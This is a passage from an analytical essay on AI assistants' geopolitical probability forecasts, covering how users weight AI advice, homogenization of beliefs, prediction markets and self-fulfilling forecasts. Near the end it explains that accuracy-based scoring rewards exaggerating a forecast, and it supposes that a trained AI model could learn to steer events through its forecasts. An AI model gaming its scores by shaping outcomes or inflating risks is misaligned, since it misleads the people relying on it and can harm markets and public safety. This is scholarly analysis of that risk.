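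The best weight depends on how the model's disagreements relate to the existing forecast's mistakes. Let *d* be the model's probability minus the existing one, and *e* the existing probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average Brier score with a weight of *w* is the average of (e + wd)², which is lowest when

w = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

If a model's forecasts are always 10 points below a crowd's, and the crowd's are 6 points too high on average, the best weight to give the model when averaging the two is 0.6. If the crowd's forecasts were right on average, the best weight would be 0, however confidently the model's forecasts were worded.

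In their data, the total weight on the models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If Polymarket is at 13% and an assistant gives 8%, a weight of 0.20 produces a combined estimate of 12%, and a weight of 0.03 produces 12.85%. A user who has already seen the price in a busy market therefore has little reason to adjust their estimate toward the assistant's. The gain from including the models on Polymarket questions was too small to distinguish from zero.

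The models tested were small open models without web search, and today's assistants may deserve more weight. A later test on 1,173 questions also showed a gain, but it could have been due to chance. Showing a model the existing forecast first cut its contribution by about half, so an assistant that looks up a market price before giving its own estimate is less useful as a second opinion than one that estimates first.

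*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no weights. One person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The method is then right 82.6% of the time, more often than the machine alone or a majority vote among three people (78.4%). It uses an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

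Errors in real data are correlated, which removed the method's advantage over the machine. In each of six datasets, including one from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and one from ForecastBench, the method beat the three-person vote but did worse than the machine alone. Berger and colleagues still favor it for important decisions because at least one person has approved every answer. An agency that adopts it for geopolitical forecasts would give up some accuracy to keep a person responsible.

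### When an answer sounds surer than the model is

Users need to know roughly how reliable an answer is to decide how much weight to give it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading them. The researchers measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it internally assigned to possible answers. People generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

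The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions had known answers, so the study did not test forecasts. But it reveals a drawback of giving reasons along with a percentage. Users may trust "about 8%" more after six paragraphs on amphibious landings than after one, even if the extra paragraphs did nothing to improve the estimate.

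The wording of a caveat also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressing uncertainty reduced overreliance, but people still followed some of the wrong answers.

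A caveat helps only when the estimate is poor, so an assistant that calls all its forecasts uncertain doesn't help users decide which ones to trust. Suppose a standard warning lowers every user's weight on advice from 0.6 to 0.3. In the example of the user with a typical error of 12 points, the warning reduces the user's error from 12.9 points to 10.3 if the assistant's error is 20 points, but raises it from 5.4 points to 8.5 if the assistant's error is 4 points.

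Making people answer first can also reduce overreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion about how to make a meal healthier. One required them to decide before they saw the suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than simply showing the AI's explanations did, but people liked them less. This gives some support to having assistants ask users for their own estimate first, though choosing ingredients is a very different task from estimating the chance of a war.

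### Officials who get numbers instead of words

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) had national security professionals read about hypothetical operations, with the uncertainties described either in words or as percentages. Those who saw percentages were less willing to approve the risky action and more willing to wait for further information. This is evidence against the long-standing worry that a precise probability will make leaders reckless because it sounds scientific.

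The likely reason is that readers can take a phrase such as "a fair chance" to mean the odds they hope for, as Kennedy did before the Bay of Pigs, while "30%" makes it clear that the plan will probably fail. The results do not show that the cautious decisions were better, since the operations were imaginary. Caution can also be a mistake, for example if it leads a government to delay evacuating its citizens.

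When the professionals made the estimates themselves, having to give percentages instead of words made them more overconfident, especially the worst forecasters. An official may therefore do better with a number from a skilled forecaster than with one of their own. This result is also a reason not to ask every user for a percentage before the assistant answers. The numbers in the scenarios did not come from an AI, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with numbers from a chatbot.

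### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN in September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

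Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

The chatbot made a factual error about cargo that was already on the ship, so the case is not evidence about how well AI predicts wars. It does show how deference to a chatbot can spread through an organization. The analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, and in a sense both were responsible, because the analyst issued the chatbot's claim as an intelligence finding.

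The officers who received the report saw a document in the usual format and gave it the weight they would give to an analyst's work. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, officials didn't learn that AI had produced at least part of the report until they examined it. The professionals in Logg, Minson and Moore's experiment knew they were getting advice and discounted it, but an officer who doesn't know that a claim came from a chatbot can't discount it for that reason.

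Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error happened under direct human supervision. Having a person involved at each step was not enough, because each could assume that someone earlier had checked. Haste may have contributed, since TechSpot also reports growing pressure on analysts to issue reports faster with AI. The final check did work, however. A single incident, known only from anonymous sources, cannot show how often such errors occur or how often analysts catch them.

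In the same way, an analyst could copy an assistant's "8%" into a briefing on Taiwan without naming the source, and ministers might take it for the considered judgment of an intelligence agency. Officials discovered the mistake about the cargo by going back to the underlying intelligence, but a mistaken 8% would be harder to correct because there is no similar record to check it against.

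## What happens when millions of people receive the same estimate

If one analyst adopts a mistaken estimate of the chance of war over Taiwan, colleagues who drew on other sources may catch the mistake. Fewer colleagues will have other sources if nearly everyone has asked the same few assistants. Researchers call this loss of variety in beliefs homogenization. It matters most when someone relies on the average of many opinions, because averaging removes only mistakes that people don't share.

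### Why an average can beat the people in it

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analyzed a contest at a country fair in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was close to the true weight. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that this happens when people guess independently and are as likely to guess too high as too low, so their errors cancel. But Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that in data from professional forecasters, a simple average often does only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random.

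One reason is that forecasters share errors. Suppose N people estimate the chance of an event, each typically missing the true chance by s percentage points, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

s²(1/N + r(1 − 1/N))

and its square root is the average's typical error. As the crowd grows, 1/N shrinks toward zero but the part that depends on r does not, so adding people cannot remove an error they have in common.

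If 1,000 people each make an estimate with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates typically misses by only 0.3 points. It misses by about 2.3 points if the correlation between their errors is 0.05, and by 7.7 points if the correlation is 0.6. At 0.6, the average of all 1,000 estimates is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

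But the advice that makes people's errors more alike may also make each person more accurate. If an assistant raises r from 0.05 to 0.6, the crowd stays as accurate as before only if the typical individual error falls from 10 points to about 2.9, which is a large improvement for any adviser to produce. The requirement is much easier to meet if people's errors were already more closely related. If r starts at 0.2, individual error only has to fall to 5.8 points.

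The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that errors are equally correlated between every pair of people, that the average counts everyone equally, and that nobody's estimates are systematically too high or too low. Real crowds break all of these assumptions to some degree.

### Better individuals, worse crowd

The correlation depends on how far people move toward the assistant's number. In the earlier example, users' own estimates typically miss by 12 points, and users move 60% of the way to the assistant's figure, which is unrelated to their errors. Suppose they all get the same figure and their errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another before they asked.

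| Assistant's typical error | Each person's error afterward | Correlation between people | Error of the average of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12.0 points | 0.20 | 5.4 points |
| 4 points | 5.4 points | 0.36 | 3.2 points |
| 8 points | 6.8 points | 0.60 | 5.3 points |
| 12 points | 8.7 points | 0.75 | 7.5 points |
| 20 points | 12.9 points | 0.89 | 12.2 points |

An assistant with a typical error of 8 points nearly halves each person's error and leaves the crowd's average estimate about as accurate as before. One with a typical error of 12 points makes that average considerably less accurate, but its users would have no reason to complain because it still improves each person's own estimate.

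The weight on the assistant's estimate that is best for an individual user is higher than the weight that is best for the crowd's average. With the 8-point assistant, a person's own estimate would be most accurate if they moved 69% of the way toward the assistant's estimate, but the average would be most accurate if everyone moved only 31% of the way. If everyone moved 69%, the error of the average would rise to 5.8 points.

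Giving many people the same estimate matters when someone needs to combine their judgments. A prediction market, a survey of experts or an agency that pools its analysts' judgments depends on differences between people's views, which shared advice removes. An electronics firm that needs a good estimate for its own use is no worse off if other firms have the same one.

### Experiments on crowds that share information

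In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) gave 144 people simple estimation tasks and found that even mild social influence made their estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. The true answer tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates, which would mislead an outsider who used the range to judge what was plausible. Participants also grew more confident as their estimates converged.

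Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individuals had become more accurate. Lorenz's group answered that the outcome might still be considered "a collective tunnel vision" (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011). As in the table, individuals can improve while the group's average does not. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* also found that individuals improved. After people in groups of six saw one another's estimates, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale, then to 9.8 after another round.

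Sharing good information can make a crowd's estimates more accurate. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment in which people who saw other participants' guesses did worse as a group, but recovered when the biologist Andrew King showed them the best guess so far. King could identify the best guess because he knew the answer, but nobody can yet identify the best estimate of whether a war will happen by 2030.

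Later work explains why such experiments disagree. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 participants. Whether influence helped depended on the combination of how centralized it was and what people initially estimated. An assistant that everyone consults is about as centralized as influence can be, so it should do the most good where the public starts far from the truth and the most harm where people's estimates vary but are already right on average. We don't know which of these describes public opinion on Taiwan.

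### Whether using several assistants restores variety

People use different assistants, and if ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made different mistakes, their users' errors would partly cancel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more similar, even when the models came from different companies. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two people who were both wrong would also choose the same answer more than a third of the time.

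*The Oracle's Fingerprint* is much closer to the subject, since many of its Metaculus questions were geopolitical. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The study compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, from earlier research on other questions.

That comparison overstates how much the models share, because the study defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome. If two forecasters both say 20% and the event happens, both have an error of 80 points, even if 20% was exactly right. The errors of completely independent forecasters would therefore also be correlated. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, which allows a rough correction. If nobody could have done better than the crowd, the correlation between the models' avoidable errors is a little over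 0.5. Asking all three models would then provide about as much information as one and a half independent forecasts.

The forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to combine AI models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026). Most leading models gave very similar probabilities. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but removing it from the best team reduced the team's accuracy far more than removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because its forecasts differed more from the rest. Accurate forecasters also agree with each other, so similar forecasts don't necessarily reflect shared mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the public would lose something if everyone switched to the most accurate assistant.

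Companies' training methods may make their models' estimates more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model trade on the answers to trivia questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. Even 1,000 copies would be equivalent to about 1.4. Between models from different families, the correlation was 0.40. In an open model whose training stages the researchers could compare, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after the stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. The questions were chosen to expose common misconceptions, which probably makes the models look more alike than they would on forecasts.

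### Evidence from metaphors and word games

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of sameness in AI answers, gave models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. When the prompt was to write a metaphor about time, most answers used a river. The study has little to do with probabilities, however.

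*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these percentages need a better point of comparison, because two answers to the same prompt score about 70% even when they express different ideas. Such answers still share a subject and a format. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs of answers in the original study passed 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether a thousand people would have been more original about time.

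Several studies look at the people who use AI rather than the models. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI-assisted stories were individually rated more creative but resembled each other more. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a group's metaphors lost variety when AI supplied the ideas but hardly any when it only polished the wording. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) models what happens as more people adopt the same agent, and finds that more varied agents and more back-and-forth with the user help preserve diversity.

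This evidence is only loosely related to forecasts of war. Metaphors have no right answer, so when people produce similar ones, variety is lost without any gain in accuracy, but people who converge on an accurate probability are better informed. The word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) is slightly closer to forecasting because players were looking for a target. On average, 86% of the words guessed in a game were unique when people played alone, 58% in mixed groups and 37% in groups made up only of AI. The AI groups kept guessing in the same area despite poor scores, but the researchers suspect that some of the variety among people was noise.

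Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting experiment is still the closest test with real users, but it did not measure how much their beliefs varied. So there is fair evidence that the models give similar geopolitical probabilities, but almost none about whether their users' beliefs on these questions are converging.

### If fewer people do their own research

Homogenization could also build up over time. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes the fear of knowledge collapse, in which reliance on language models shrinks the range of ideas a society knows. On questions about Taiwan, for example, fewer people might read Chinese military journals if an assistant gave them a passable answer in seconds. People might then publish fewer findings of their own, leaving later assistants with less to learn from.

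The evidence for this comes mostly from models and simulations. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines one prominent economic model and takes the risk seriously, but points out that the predicted collapse depends on how sharply people cut back their own efforts when AI is available. The work behind the model did not measure this. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge itself, which looks increasingly doubtful. One remedy proposed with the model is to make AI deliberately imprecise, as an assistant would be if it said "unlikely" when it could have said "8%". *Cognitive Commons* considers this mostly unworkable because competitors would offer the precise answer.

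A mixture of models may slow the process. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) simulated groups of models that learned from their own collective output for ten rounds, and found that diversity among the models reduced the collapse. But the simulation left out the new information that analysts and journalists still add.

### The loop between assistants and prediction markets

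Agreement between an assistant and a prediction market is weaker evidence for their estimate if the assistant has read the market price and the traders have asked an assistant.

In forecasting tests, models given a prediction market price often keep their estimates close to it, and some products now display these prices to users. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT began showing figures from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, during the World Cup. The feature covered only football, labeled its source and did not allow betting. Google shows Kalshi and Polymarket prices in its search results.

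There is less evidence that AI opinions move prices. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade Kalshi contracts or to use Kalshi's odds to guide other investments (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The customer chooses the strategy and approves fixed rules before the agent trades, so the agent cannot trade on its own view of Taiwan. But customers could ask an assistant which strategy to choose.

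When an assistant relies on market prices and traders rely on the assistant's estimates, the loop hides disagreement. Suppose the traders' own evidence points to 13% and the assistant's points to 8%. The assistant gives 80% of the weight to the market price and 20% to its own evidence, while the traders weight the assistant's figure and their own evidence equally. If each side keeps adjusting to the other, the market settles at 12.2% and the assistant at 11.3%. The five-point disagreement has shrunk to less than one point, although nobody has learned anything new about China.

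Prediction markets have some protection against many people relying on the same estimate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 0.2% of the traders in Kalshi's political markets accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. These traders made a profit on average, while people who traded only once lost more than half of what they staked. Casual users who follow ChatGPT's advice therefore barely move the price, and a large trader who spots a mistake in that advice can make money by betting against it. This protection fails if the large traders rely on the same models. It is also weak for contracts that pay out years from now, because correcting their prices ties up money for little return.

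*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI traders with accurate information about that value replaced traders who bought and sold at random. If the AI traders had shared a false belief, their agreement could have moved prices away from the true value just as efficiently.

For now, assistants' forecasts and market prices seem to contain different information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with prices from busy markets and got the best results by giving the AI about a third of the weight. The combination would not have helped if the AI had only repeated the price. Douven's 15 models were much less accurate than the Manifold market, even when he compared them with its prices from the date their training data ended. Traders who replaced their own research with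 such models would therefore discard information.

### Television, wire services and polls

People formed similar opinions about distant wars long before ChatGPT. A news agency's report can appear in hundreds of papers on the same morning, and one poll can shape a week's commentary. Prediction market odds are now a shared source too. The Next Web reports that CNN has an exclusive deal to use Kalshi's figures on air and that Dow Jones has one for Polymarket's. On this view, assistants are only the latest shared source, and their effect should be judged against a public whose errors are already correlated.

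Some of the data in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* support this. On 90 geopolitical questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd overstated the chance of "yes" by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The three models overstated it by 7.4 points across all the study's geopolitical questions. The models may well have learned this bias from the same news and commentary that people read. If so, they add less new error than critics fear, but they are also a poorer check on the user's own thinking. The table of crowd errors above would also make assistants look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that their errors are unrelated to those of their users.

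A news agency reports that ships have left port and readers decide for themselves how worried to be, while an assistant can also supply the conclusion. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) says that the media have long influenced which subjects people consider important, and that a few privately owned models could gain the same power over what people know.

Assistants are less uniform than television in one respect, because their answers vary from run to run. This random variation largely cancels out across a crowd. Suppose the 8-point assistant's typical error combines a random part of 4 points with a part of about 6.9 points that is the same for everyone. The crowd's error in the earlier example is then 4.7 points instead of 5.3. If a company saved one answer and gave it to every user for consistency, the random part would become a shared mistake. The company could avoid this by averaging many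 runs and saving the average instead.

Defenders of numerical answers also argue that nothing is lost when people converge on a correct figure. If the chance of an invasion is 8%, nobody benefits when some people believe 1% and others 40%. The table supports this for an assistant with a 4-point error, which makes both the individuals and the crowd more accurate. Critics worry about the occasional large mistake. Without the shared estimate, people who arrived at 30% on their own would have looked for evidence and argued with the rest, and they might have been right.

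*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people judging online posts one after another, each with help from AI. In the model, the group settled on the right answer 85% of the time when everyone shared one fairly accurate AI signal, and 99% of the time when each person received a separate, independent one. Real assistants cannot offer that much independence because they learn from overlapping material. Giving them different evidence may recover part of it, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this helps teams of AI agents avoid herding.

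If an assistant declines to give a number, many users will still share a source, because they will turn to a pundit or to whichever market is in the news. The most prominent source may not be the best one. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites an analysis of markets on the 2024 US elections in which 67% of Polymarket's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 93% on the much smaller PredictIt. The platforms differed in many ways, so size may not be the cause. If users would otherwise rely on a worse shared source, an assistant's estimate could reduce the error they have in common. No study has tracked where people look for an estimate after an assistant declines to give one.

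### What would show harm

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to forecast alone, with an assistant that gives only reasons, with one that also gives its own estimate, or with one that reports a market price. Another group could receive estimates from several models. The researchers would then compare the accuracy of individual forecasts with that of each group's average forecast.

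Aitchison and colleagues use an identity that makes the comparison exact. On any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. If two people say 5% and 15% and the event does not happen, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0225, which average 0.0125. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.0025, gives 0.0100, which is the squared error of their 10% average. An assistant therefore makes the crowd's average forecast less accurate when it reduces the variance by more than it reduces the individuals' average squared error.

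Researchers can measure the loss of variance at once, but they have to wait for outcomes, possibly for a long time, to learn whether accuracy made up for it. Suppose that, on events with a true chance of about 20%, an assistant raises the crowd's typical error from 5.4 to 7.5 points, as the 12-point assistant does in the table. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 questions before the difference reached 1.96 standard errors. They would learn sooner from forecasts of quantities, such as the number of Chinese military flights near Taiwan next month, because they could measure how far each forecast missed.

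The existing test on real forecasters is too weak to be conclusive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts tended to move toward the models' estimates, but they also moved toward the true outcomes. After adjusting for that, the study found no clear influence from the models. With so few questions, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people could have relied on ChatGPT for long. It also measured how much the crowd's forecasts varied across questions, not how much people disagreed on any one question.

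Updates to the assistants offer a better opportunity to measure their influence. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT raises its estimate for Taiwan from 8% to 14% in a week without important news. Researchers already surveying a panel of users and non-users could check whether the users' own estimates rose, and whether Polymarket's price did too. If both moved toward 14%, the update would almost certainly be the cause.

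## Whether a widely shared forecast changes the event

If an assistant's estimate changes what millions of people believe about Taiwan, it may also change what some of them do, and so change the chance of war. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Whoever spread the rumor can then point to the collapse as proof, even though the rumor was false when it started. By contrast, predicting when Halley's comet will return does not affect its orbit.

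The sociologist Robert Merton thought that expecting a war could help cause it, because two countries that both consider war inevitable keep arming against each other. He also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that stops it from coming true. This is now usually called a self-defeating forecast.

### How a number could raise or lower the risk

Suppose a widely quoted estimate of the chance that China invades Taiwan jumped from 8% to 30%. Investors might move money out of Taiwan, and insurers might charge more to cover ships in the strait. Both would weaken the economy that pays for the island's defense, and Beijing might conclude that pressure works. If Washington responded by sending Taiwan more weapons, Beijing might decide to attack before they arrived. But the same weapons might convince Beijing that a landing would fail, and Taiwan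 might use the warning to train reservists and stockpile fuel.

A low estimate could also make the event more or less likely. A 1% estimate for a war over Taiwan might keep investors in place and both militaries calm, but it might also lead Taiwan's legislature to put off buying missiles that would help keep the risk low.

These paths are plausible, but it is hard to say which would have the largest effect. Anyone who opposes publishing a probability estimate because it could cause a war therefore has to explain why the dangerous reactions would outweigh the protective ones.

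### The number that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would always defeat itself, because people would act on it and change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives a simple version of the argument.

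Imagine that the chance of an invasion is 10% if the published forecast is zero, and that it falls by half a point for each point published because Taiwan and the United States prepare more. A forecaster who privately arrives at 10% and announces it makes the chance 5%. Announcing 5% instead makes it 7.5%. A published forecast of p comes true only if

p = 10% − 0.5p

which gives 1.5p = 10%, or p = 6.7%.

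Even if publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, some forecast will match the true chance once published, provided that the true chance changes without sudden jumps as the published number varies. The true chance cannot be below a published forecast of 0% or above one of 100%, so the two must be equal at some number from 0% to 100%.

The argument fails if the response changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose Washington sends a fleet whenever the published figure reaches 8%, and the fleet cuts the chance of an invasion from 10% to 2%. Every published figure below 8% is then too low, and every figure of 8% or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may also not exist in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy under uncertainty, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

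Even where a correct number exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If each published point lowered the chance of an invasion by a quarter of a point instead of half, the correct forecast would be 8%.

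Trial and error works in the original example, where the successive figures are 10%, 5%, 7.5%, 6.25% and 6.9%. It fails if people react too strongly to the forecast. If each percentage point in the published forecast lowered the chance of the event by 1.5 points from 10%, announcing 5% would make the actual chance 2.5%, announcing 2.5% would make it 6.25%, and each further revision would miss by more.

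Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, even if outcomes respond abruptly to the predictions and the forecaster doesn't know in advance how they will respond. The method uses data from many outcomes, such as the later health of thousands of patients, so it would be little help in forecasting an invasion of Taiwan, which may happen once or not at all.

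### Why it may be the wrong number to publish

In the original example, publishing 6.7% is honest and leaves a 6.7% chance of war. Publishing 20% would reduce the chance to zero, so the forecast would be badly wrong but there would be no invasion. The example shows that when people act on a forecast, a less accurate one can be more useful. This does not justify exaggerating, because a false alarm also does harm, such as lost investment and families leaving home, and it would stop working once people learned that the forecaster exaggerated.

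Scoring rules make the problem worse. An honest forecast is guaranteed the best (lowest) expected Brier score only if the forecast does not affect the event. In this example, the expected score for publishing p is 0.1 − 0.7p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 17.5%. Publishing that figure would reduce the true chance to 1.25% and give an expected score of 0.039, compared with 0.062 for the honest 6.7%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore exaggerate the danger.

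In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never the one that comes true. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that bring the two as close together as desired if the forecaster's influence is limited, but they proved that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

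When forecasts are self-fulfilling, rewarding forecasters only for accuracy can be dangerous. In an extreme case, the chance of a war would always equal the published probability. Publishing 0% would prevent the war and publishing 100% would guarantee it. Both forecasts would get a perfect Brier score, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer peace to war. Publishing 50% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would give people no indication of which outcome to expect.

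Researchers call the study of such effects performative prediction, after the 2020 paper of that name, in which Perdomo and his coauthors set out the theory. A prediction is "stable" if the outcomes that follow it give no reason to change it, and "optimal" if it has the smallest error after allowing for its own influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the evidence people see never challenges them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that search for a stable prediction arrive at the least accurate one available.

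There may also be several stable predictions. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the forecast matches the resulting risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. If the newspaper starts at 50% and keeps updating its forecast to match the risk, it ends near 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends near 90%. Depositors would prefer 10%, but the newspaper has no reason to choose it if its only goal is calibration, because all three forecasts are calibrated.

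An AI model might learn to steer events with its forecasts if its training rewarded accuracy on events those forecasts had influenced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a model whose prediction of a stock market fall sets off the selling that causes it. Each investor may have good reason to sell even if all would be better off holding, and the same could be true of investors leaving Taiwan. A company can largely avoid creating this incentive by training its model on questions whose outcomes were fixed before the model answered them.

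### What election forecasts do to voters

Elections provide better evidence than wars because researchers can show people different forecasts and watch what they do. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which they would favor one candidate. They were shown that candidate's projected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The table compares people who read two equivalent descriptions of the same race.

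| What people read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read the probability expected a much bigger victory. Nearly one in ten of those shown only a probability apparently mistook it for a vote share. About 93% of all participants said they would vote, whatever they had read.

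In the second experiment, 1,171 people could pay $1 in each of five rounds to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast with a randomly chosen win probability and vote share. Raising either team's forecast chance of winning from 50% to 70% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and raising it from 50% to 90% reduced voting by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

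The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the first experiment found the opposite of overconfidence. The table partly supports him, since people told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 70%. But they also expected a landslide, which may well lead some people to stay home. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities distort how people see a race but found no significant effect on people's intention to vote. He added that the distortion is small in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. Westwood and his coauthors replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, so their second experiment charged participants to vote.

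Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reviewed both sets of studies. He concluded that their findings about people's beliefs are consistent, that Urminsky's data are too noisy to rule out an effect on turnout, and that he did not know whether such forecasts could swing an election. His uncertainty seems justified, because a game with a $1 fee is very different from a presidential election, and Westwood and colleagues could not say whether forecasts decided the 2016 result.

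The experiments on voters are even weaker evidence about wars. A voter stays home because one vote seems unlikely to matter, but a handful of leaders with their own intelligence services would decide whether to invade Taiwan. The experiments are more relevant to public complacency, for example if a low probability estimate persuaded Taiwanese voters that higher defense spending was unnecessary.

Financial markets can react to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%, because of an error in how its model handled partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50% and that US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Both moves could have had other causes,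 but little other news was breaking. A mistaken forecast of war could plausibly lead investors to move money out of Taiwan in the same way.

### When money depends on a map or a news report

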